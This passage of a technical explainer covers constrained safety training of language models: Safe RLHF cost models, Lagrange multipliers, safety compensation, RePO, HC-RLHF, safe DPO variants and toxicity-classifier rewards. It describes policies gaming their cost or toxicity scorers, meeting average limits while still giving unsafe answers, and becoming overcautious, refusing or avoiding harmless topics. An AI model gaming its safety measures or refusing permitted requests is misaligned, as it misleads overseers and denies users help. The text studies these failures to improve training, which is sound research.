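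The loss for the cost model uses both kinds of data:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_l)) + \log\sigma(s_w C(y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and the label $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison, while the label terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. For example, a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if the answer is labelled harmful, but 2.13 if it is labelled safe. On test data, the cost models from three successive rounds of training gave 96%, 85% and 86% of answers a cost with the correct sign.

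### Adjusting the weight

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\theta\ \ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - \tau\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. If the average cost exceeds the limit, the bracketed term is positive, and raising $\lambda$ increases the penalty until it rules the policy out.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this approach when the objective includes a KL penalty. For any fixed $\lambda$, the ideal policy is the starting model reweighted by $\exp((R-\lambda C)/\beta)$, as with a weighted sum. Raising $\lambda$ never raises that policy's average cost. Therefore, as long as some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, the constrained problem has the same solution as a weighted sum with the right fixed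 weight. The constraint is a way to find that weight, and it doesn't make any new ideal policies available.

Dai and colleagues alternate between two updates. In the first, PPO trains the policy on the combined reward $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. Because of the division, a rising $\lambda$ moves weight from helpfulness to harm without making the whole signal larger, so the KL penalty keeps its relative strength. The second update changes the multiplier:

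$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k - \tau)$$

Here $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

The table shows three updates with the settings from the last round of their experiment, where $\lambda$ starts at 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and the limit is −3. The average costs are invented. The last two columns show $R - \lambda C$ for two answers to the earlier question about mixing cleaning products. The detailed borderline answer has a reward of 5.2 and a cost of 1.5, and the safe partial answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1.

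| | Average cost | Excess over limit | New $\lambda$ | Borderline answer | Safe partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 | **3.70** | 3.00 |
| Update 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 | **3.37** | 3.22 |
| Update 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.35 | 3.18 | **3.35** |
| Update 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.21 | **3.39** | 3.21 |

The first two updates raise $\lambda$ until the safe partial answer scores higher than the borderline answer. By the third update, the average is below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls and the borderline answer scores higher again.

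Because of such swings, the final policy depends on when training stops. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that developers deploy the last policy from a run, so a guarantee about the average over the run may not be enough. It proposes modifying both updates so that the last policy converges too.

### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

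Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. In each of three training rounds, they collected answers from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, fitted new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. From the second round on, researchers also tried to draw harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

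Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When human judges compared the two models' answers, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer its answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

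These results date from 2023, and the starting model gave harmful answers half the time, which left far more room for improvement than a current assistant does. Each round also introduced new prompts, labels and scorers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, add that Safe RLHF often produces exaggerated safety, meaning answers that are harmless but unhelpful.

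In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by training policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still rated the policy trained with the multiplier higher. In theory one fixed weight should do just as well, so either the best weight lay between those they tried, or changing the weight during the run helped PPO find a better policy.

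Differences in tuning could also produce such a gap. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), Safe RLHF reached an average reward of 4.05, while PPO trained on the reward alone reached 2.78. Adding a constraint can't raise the highest reward a policy can reach, so the reward-only run must have ended well below that maximum.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

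Suppose a policy answers two prompts, and the costs of its answers are +2 and −3. The average cost is −0.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the first answer is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation.

Once the average cost meets the limit, the multiplier falls, which weakens the penalty on any answers that are still unsafe. The penalty also drops by the same amount whether the safe answer's cost goes from −3 to −5 or the unsafe answer's cost goes from +2 to 0. A policy may therefore reach the limit by becoming even more cautious where it was already safe. A stricter limit can still let unsafe answers through. For example, costs of +2 and −9 average −3.5, which meets a limit of −3.

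Rectified policy optimisation, or RePO, counts only positive costs:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big]$$

In the example, the two answers now count as 2 and 0, which average 1, so the policy still violates the constraint. RePO trains answers with a cost of zero or less on helpfulness alone, and answers with a positive cost on $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average positive cost. It never falls, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control.

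They prove that this problem is equivalent to a limit on each answer if $\lambda$ can grow without bound. The cap on $\lambda$ removes that guarantee, because at any finite $\lambda$ a helpful enough answer can offset its penalty.

To show the difference, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average made it no safer. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared the methods on Alpaca-7B and the newer Llama 3.2 3B:

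| | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

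Safety compensation is clear in the Llama results. After Safe RLHF, the average cost was far below zero, but 23% of answers had a cost above zero. RePO reduced that share to 9% without lowering the reward.

GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did, partly because it judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts. But the cost model in the table also supplied the training signal for RePO, so a policy that had learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes would look safe by this measure. GPT-4's judgments are therefore better evidence, and they still favour RePO, although GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

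*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the trained policy's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. At every cost level, the trained policy must be no more likely than the starting model to write an answer above that level, so many very safe answers can't offset an increase in very harmful ones.

### A limit that holds with high confidence

Even if the average is the right thing to limit, training can only estimate it from a sample, and the estimate may fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two stages. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains a policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

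$$\bar C + K s \le \tau$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs and $K$ is a safety margin that shrinks as samples grow. The program then runs a safety test on $m$ prompts that it kept aside. From the new answers it computes an upper confidence bound on the true average cost:

$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

The factor $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for $\delta = 0.1$. If $U$ is within the limit, the program returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

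Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the test samples are independent and that their average is normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. The guarantee applies in deployment only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold when people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

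Since the guarantee concerns the average cost, it allows safety compensation. If half of a policy's answers cost +2 and half cost −3, then with 4,000 test prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, $U$ is about −0.45, so the policy passes a limit of zero even though half its answers are unsafe. The constraint used during training is harder to satisfy. With a batch of 64 and the paper's recommended settings, $K$ is about 0.7 and the left-hand side is about +1.2. That constraint would push the policy towards less varied costs, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

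The limit itself is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the terms for safe and unsafe labels. Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so an average cost below zero has no fixed relation to the share of answers that people would call harmful.

In 30 training runs with the small model Qwen2-1.5B, no returned policy exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the highest the guarantee allowed, all 30 runs would stay within the limit only about 4% of the time. Every candidate passed the safety test, so these runs show little about how well the test rejects bad policies. In single runs with Llama 3.2 3B at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more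 harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, and it rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30.

### A large fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give up the adjustable multiplier. They choose one weight and apply it only while the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-\tau,\ 0\big)$$

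RePO applies the maximum to each answer, whereas here it applies to the average.

The case for a fixed weight rests on a short argument. The best policy within the limit pays no penalty. A policy that exceeds the limit by $v$ pays $\lambda v$, so it can come out ahead only if its extra reward is at least that much. Because rewards are bounded, a large enough $\lambda$ makes any sizeable violation unprofitable. Pandit and colleagues' theorem states that if no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the ideal policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, $\lambda$ would have to be 100. (If rewards can be negative, the extra reward can reach $2R_{\max}$, and the argument requires twice that weight.)

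The theorem describes the ideal policy, which PPO may not find. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues also picked a moderate weight by trial and did not use $R_{\max}$, so nothing ensures that the trained model meets the theorem's condition. They state that their objective enforces safety on average and not for each answer. Their cost scale limits safety compensation, though, because it runs from 0 to 1, so a safe answer can't have a negative cost. If the average cost is at most 0.05, for instance, no more than 10% of answers can have a cost above 0.5.

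Their cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. They argue that comparisons can outweigh the labels in Dai and colleagues' cost model, because $k$ answers to a prompt yield $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. However, the loss given earlier includes two label terms for every comparison. If the scores can take any values, minimizing this loss gives a safe answer a positive cost only if an annotator ranked a safe answer as more harmful than one labelled harmful.

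Pandit and colleagues have stronger evidence for their other complaint, that the older cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock. The answer was that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that one should call a locksmith or wait. The older model scored this answer as unsafe. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, the older model rated 94 as safe and the new one rated 786 as safe. Human reviewers agreed with 714 of those 786. Each model was right about 91% of the time when it rated an answer as safe. The older model's main fault was therefore rating safe answers as unsafe, which would teach a policy to be overcautious.

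The figure of 94 out of 1,000 is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 85% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data. The cost model may do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, but it reduced harm much less than their combined loss did. The two studies used different data and classifiers, so they don't show which kind of cost model is better.

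Pandit and colleagues asked people to compare the trained policies' answers to 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, the judges preferred the new policy's answer in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. The gap was much larger on 120 jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to draw out harmful answers. There, the new cost model classified 14 of the new policy's answers as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's, but that cost model had been used to train only the new policy. The study also changed the cost model and the penalty together, so it can't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

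The guarantees from HC-RLHF and Certifiable Safe RLHF apply to a cost model's average score. If the cost model overlooks some kind of harm, a policy can produce any amount of it and remain within the limit. Optimisation makes this more likely, because the objective rewards answers that are helpful and harmful but have a low cost. A smaller $\delta$ or a larger $\lambda$ doesn't fix the cost model's error.

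### Training on fixed pairs of answers

Developers can pursue the same trade-off without having the policy write new answers at each step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the policy itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

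In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards matters, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a trainer can minimise on a fixed set of answer pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big), \qquad d_i = \log\pi(y_i \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer again, and $d_i$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. Training makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$.

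*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) presents constrained DPO, which keeps the multiplier. The method scores the answers in the dataset with a reward model and a cost model, then draws new preferences according to $R - \lambda C$. The borderline answer in the earlier table would win 67% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 46% at $\lambda = 1.35$. The trainer fits a policy to these preferences, estimates the policy's average cost, adjusts $\lambda$ and repeats the process.

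*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires only a safe or unsafe label for each answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *BSO*. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the trainer swaps them, making the safe answer the preferred one. If both are unsafe, the trainer drops the pair. In pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss also subtracts a margin $\Delta$ inside $\sigma$, which strengthens the push towards the safe answer. The swap has the same effect on the ranking as a penalty too large for any helpfulness to offset. SafeDPO thus aims to impose a limit on every answer, under which safety compensation can't arise. Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety, but more conservative answers.

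The method in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024), or BFPO, sets a target for how much training should shift the odds between two answers, and penalises the squared distance from it. The target depends on the safety labels. If 1 means safe, 0 means unsafe and the method's offset is ½, the targets for the more helpful answer, up to a scale factor, are:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
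|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | +½ |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −½ |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

When both answers are unsafe, training favours the less helpful one, which makes sense if better instructions for something dangerous do more damage.

Liu, Zheng and Sun compared constrained DPO with the model from the first round of Safe RLHF. The figures are averages over 2,000 prompts with five answers each:

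| | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |

The constrained DPO paper chooses $\lambda = 0.4$ because it gives the highest reward while keeping the average cost within the limit of zero. However, the costs of that model's answers had a standard deviation of 16.70, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, nearly half the answers would be above zero. The comparison with Safe RLHF also isn't quite fair, because constrained DPO started from Llama 2 and Safe RLHF from the older and weaker Alpaca.

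Peng and colleagues compared Safe RLHF and RePO, which both use PPO, with SACPO, a method by Wachi, Tran and colleagues that applies DPO in separate steps for helpfulness and safety. With Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 81% of SACPO's answers safe, compared with 91% for Safe RLHF, but GPT-4 rated 60% of SACPO's answers safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. With Llama 3.2 3B, SACPO raised the reward by 2.90 but left the average cost at 4.12, above the limit, and GPT-4 rated only 25% of its answers safe, compared with 46% for Safe RLHF. RePO was the safest in every case. In Pandit and colleagues' human comparisons, their PPO-trained policy beat SACPO by 695 to 461 on helpfulness, but only by 554 to 509 on harmlessness.

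*Every Sample Counts* (2026) is more favourable to the simpler methods, stating that losses such as DPO's can match and often exceed reinforcement learning for this purpose. Nguyen and colleagues found that Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO all improved safety but reduced helpfulness somewhat on two small models. Their own method, a generalisation of SafeDPO, did better on both. It also has a penalty that the developer must set by hand. They tried values from 5 to 50 on a model with half a billion parameters and got the best balance at 30. From 40 upwards, the model became more cautious and lost reward without becoming safer.

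## Penalties from toxicity classifiers

Safe RLHF needed crowdworkers to label answers before it could penalise harm. Developers can skip that step for toxic language because classifiers for moderating online comments already exist. Researchers have mostly used Perspective API, a Google service that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Their best-known experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used small models that continue a text instead of answering a user. Their numerical results are a poor guide to current assistants, but the penalty still works the same way.

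### From a prompt to an update

Most of these studies take their prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built this dataset from 100,000 English sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. They kept the first half of each sentence as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts score at least 0.5 and so count as toxic themselves.

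One prompt is "I cant believe the people of". Suppose the policy is GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it continues with "this town voted for him. They are idiots. The next election is in May." The classifier gives this continuation a toxicity of, say, 0.70. The usual reward is one minus the toxicity, or 0.30 here. If PPO's value model had predicted 0.90 for this prompt, the advantage is −0.60, and the update makes the continuation less likely. A continuation that praised the town for rebuilding its school might get a reward of 0.95 and become slightly more likely.

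This reward has no term for doing the task well, so only the KL penalty keeps the text fluent and relevant. A rewrite of a toxic comment must also preserve the comment's meaning, so *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a rewriting model using GRPO with a reward for both lower toxicity and similarity to the original.

### Measuring toxicity and fluency

Gehman and colleagues had each model write $k = 25$ continuations per prompt and reported two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over the set of prompts $P$:

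$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\ \max_{i \le k}\ t(y_i)$$

Here $t(y_i)$ is the classifier's score for continuation $i$. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

A small version of GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 88% on toxic ones. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, did no better. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer open models on another set of toxic prompts and reports toxicity probabilities of 98% for Gemma 7B and 99.5% for Mistral 7B.

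Both measures depend on the most toxic of the $k$ continuations sampled for each prompt, so they rise with $k$. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 48% over 25 continuations would mean that only 2.6% of single continuations were toxic. With four continuations per prompt, the same model would have a toxicity probability of about 10%. Some studies therefore add measures that don't depend on $k$. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) includes the average score, and *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the classifier flags.

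Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text that scores 0.7 on a toxicity classifier isn't necessarily more toxic than one that scores 0.5; the classifier is only more confident that it is toxic. A reward based on the score can therefore penalise a mild but unmistakable insult more than a veiled threat.

Researchers also check whether the text is still readable and varied. For fluency they use perplexity, which measures how hard a text of $n$ tokens is for another language model $q$ to predict:

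$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log q(y_j \mid y_{<j})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the other model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is usually better, but repetitive text also scores low because it is easy to predict. Diversity helps detect this repetition. It is the number of different two-token or three-token sequences in a text, divided by the text's length.

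### Quark and PPO

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) compared PPO with their own method, Quark. Quark samples continuations, scores them with Perspective and sorts them into five equal groups from most to least toxic. It then trains the model, with a KL penalty, to predict the text in all five groups, using a label in front of each prompt to mark the group. When generating new text, the model always receives the label of the least toxic group. Quark isn't strictly a policy-gradient method, since it uses a continuation's rank where PPO uses its advantage.

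Both methods started from GPT-2 Large and trained on 85,000 prompts. The test used 10,000 other prompts, none of them toxic, with 25 continuations each:

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity (two-token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |

Both methods also reduced toxicity on story-writing prompts, which were not used in training. The toxicity probability fell from 61% to 4.8% with PPO and to 1.8% with Quark.

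Lu and colleagues also tried training on the least toxic group alone. On their validation prompts, this lowered the toxicity probability from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.43. A policy can evidently reduce its measured toxicity by writing the same few things repeatedly. Removing the KL penalty from the full method raised perplexity only to 13.3, perhaps because Quark keeps training on all five groups.

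Human raters saw a smaller improvement than the classifier measured. When they compared pairs of continuations for 100 of the test prompts, they found Quark's less toxic in 21% of cases and GPT-2's in 7%. They split evenly between Quark and PPO, at 12% each, although Quark led by 15% to 8% on the story prompts. The improvement looked smaller partly because the raters saw continuations picked at random, few of which are toxic even before training, while the automatic measures use the most toxic of 25.

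### Scoring each sentence

In the example about the town, the insult is in the second sentence, but the reward of 0.30 applies to the whole continuation. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead ran the classifier after every sentence. The reward for a sentence is the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. With invented scores, and counting an empty text as zero, the example works out like this:

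| | "…voted for him." | "They are idiots." | "The next election is in May." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text so far | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Reward for the sentence | −0.05 | −0.75 | +0.10 |
| Sum of this and later rewards | −0.70 | −0.65 | +0.10 |

The three rewards add up to −0.70, which is the whole-text reward minus 1. The intermediate scores cancel for any continuation, so if the trainer doesn't discount later rewards, both schemes have the same ideal policy. They differ in how quickly PPO can find it. If the only reward comes at the end, the value model has to learn that the second sentence caused the low score. Sentence rewards penalize the insult where it occurs, so the harmless last sentence isn't penalized for it. Wu and colleagues used a smaller GPT-2 as the value model to save memory, which may have made sentence rewards more useful.

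They trained GPT-2 Large with PPO under each scheme, with continuations of up to 48 tokens, and averaged three runs:

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps and left diversity unchanged, but they require an extra call to the classifier for each additional sentence. These toxicity figures aren't comparable with Quark's, because Wu and colleagues took the worst of four continuations, while Quark's figures use the worst of 25. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so a better score could mean either less toxic text or text that exploits the classifier's mistakes.

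### Training on the worst answers

All these rewards aim at the average continuation. Suppose eight of ten continuations have a toxicity of 0.02 and the others have 0.5 and 0.9. The average is only 0.16, but the worst fifth averages 0.70. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train on that worst fraction directly. The quantity they maximise is called conditional value at risk, a measure of bad outcomes that is common in finance:

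$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\eta\ \Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - G,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $G$ is the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, $\alpha$ is the fraction of answers that count, and $\eta$ is a threshold that separates them from the rest. Apart from a correction for the KL penalty, the policy gradient weights each answer by the expression in braces, without taking the average.

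If $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is −0.1, and the reward is minus the toxicity, then, ignoring the KL penalty, the eight harmless continuations each score −0.1 and the other two score −2.1 and −4.1. Making a harmless continuation milder therefore does not raise its score, and toxicity beyond the threshold is multiplied by five. This prevents safety compensation among the answers to a single prompt. A second, smaller network learns to predict the threshold.

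Chaudhary and colleagues introduced training on the worst fraction in 2024, but their method needs a separate policy for each value of $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues give $\alpha$ to the policy as an input, so a developer can change it after training. A small network uses $\alpha$ to mix five sets of extra parameters, which together add about 1% to the model's size.

The main experiment used Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, and an open toxicity classifier called toxic-bert. The table shows the average toxicity of the worst answers over five runs. The two policies with a fixed fraction use the 2024 method.

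| | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.292 | 0.191 | 0.121 | 0.094 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Adjustable policy | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Training on nearly all answers still left some very toxic ones, which mostly didn't show in the broader average. Focusing training on the worst tenth cut the toxicity of the worst fifth by almost two thirds without worsening the broader average.

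The case for making $\alpha$ adjustable is weaker here because the policy trained on the worst tenth did about as well at every level. Liu and colleagues argue that a larger $\alpha$ avoids needless caution in settings such as creative writing, but toxicity scores don't measure whether it does.

To check the classifier, they used a much larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, to rate the answers for safety. It rated the untrained model's answer safer than the adjustable policy's in at most 2.4% of comparisons, so it is unlikely that the policy had merely learned to exploit errors in toxic-bert. They also ran experiments on models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters, but they acknowledge that they have not yet done a human evaluation.

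### Harmless text that scores as toxic

Perspective, a toxicity classifier, was trained on human-written comments from news sites and Wikipedia, and it is less reliable on text from a language model. Gehman and colleagues judged samples of both kinds of text themselves and agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 human-written documents and 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts.

The mistakes affect some groups more than others. Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man" and to African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace this to the training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness. A large share of abusive comments also target minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often in toxic examples,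 and classifiers learn to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

Reinforcement learning can magnify such an error. Suppose a classifier gives a toxicity score of 0.1 to "He and his wife run the bakery" and 0.5 to "He and his husband run the bakery". With a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal policy divides the odds of the second sentence relative to the first by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The policy would rarely mention men's husbands, although neither sentence is toxic.

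Xu and colleagues measured this kind of damage in GPT-2 Medium. They tested four other ways of reducing toxicity, such as further training on non-toxic text and steering each token with a classifier. None used policy gradients, but all relied on the same kind of labelled data. The researchers computed the model's perplexity on harmless tweets, and a rise means the model has become worse at handling that language. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in the comparison dialect, which they call white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority groups.

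Stronger steering widened the gap. Before any treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on the same tweets in white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, the ratio was almost 400. Crowdworkers also rated the treated models' continuations of the African American English tweets as less relevant, less fluent and further from the original style than those of the white-aligned tweets.

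A model could avoid a subject almost completely and still look unbiased if bias is measured by the change in perplexity. If training makes a 100-token text a hundred times less likely, the text's perplexity rises by less than 5%, because perplexity averages the change over all the tokens. Welbl and colleagues prove a similar bound for models whose output passes through a filter.

### Where human raters disagree with the classifier

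Welbl and colleagues tried to make a model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic by removing toxic documents from the training data, discarding toxic samples at generation time, and steering the model with a classifier. Combining all three methods cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%. For each setting, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations, chosen to include many with high toxicity scores. The raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, and their average ratings mostly ranked the methods in the same order as Perspective did.

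After the strongest detoxification treatments, raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a toxicity classifier flags. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 300 of 10,000 continuations are toxic, it flags 367, of which 270 are toxic. If training reduces the toxic ones to 10, it flags about 109, of which only 9 are toxic. From then on, a policy trained with this classifier would receive most of its penalties for harmless text. Its measured toxicity would keep falling as it learned to avoid the words that trigger false alarms. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering such scores further would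 make text less toxic to readers.

Their test with tweets as prompts found a similar disagreement. After the heaviest data filtering, Perspective still gave a toxicity probability of 22% for prompts in African American English and 14% for those in white-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 samples for each dialect and gave average toxicities of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

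Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Agreement between the raters was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

### Correcting the classifier

If the classifier is at fault, training with a fairer one should produce a fairer policy. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained their own classifier on labelled public comments to detect toxicity, its type, and any mention of gender, religion, race or sexual orientation. They hoped that learning to recognise these mentions as a separate task would stop the classifier from treating them as insults. The reward used only the classifier's toxicity output.

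They then trained the smallest GPT-2 with PPO. As the baseline, they used the reward for the continuation that the policy writes when it picks the most likely token at every step. Perspective played no part in the training, but it scored the results, with 20 continuations per prompt:

| | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 70% | 4% |
| Non-toxic prompts | 23% | 0.5% |

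These gains can't come from exploiting Perspective directly, though the two classifiers may share some mistakes. Faal and colleagues also used the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders, races and religions as prompts. Toxicity fell for every group, and by more than with the other methods they tried. But Xu and colleagues objected that detoxified models lose the ability to write about minorities or in their dialects. Low toxicity scores don't show whether a model has kept this ability, because a model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Islam would also get low scores.

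### The end of Perspective API

Google is closing Perspective API, which will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe how heavily research came to depend on it. They criticise Google for updating the classifier without version numbers, which makes published results hard to reproduce. They also criticise researchers for using its scores as both the training target and the measure of success.

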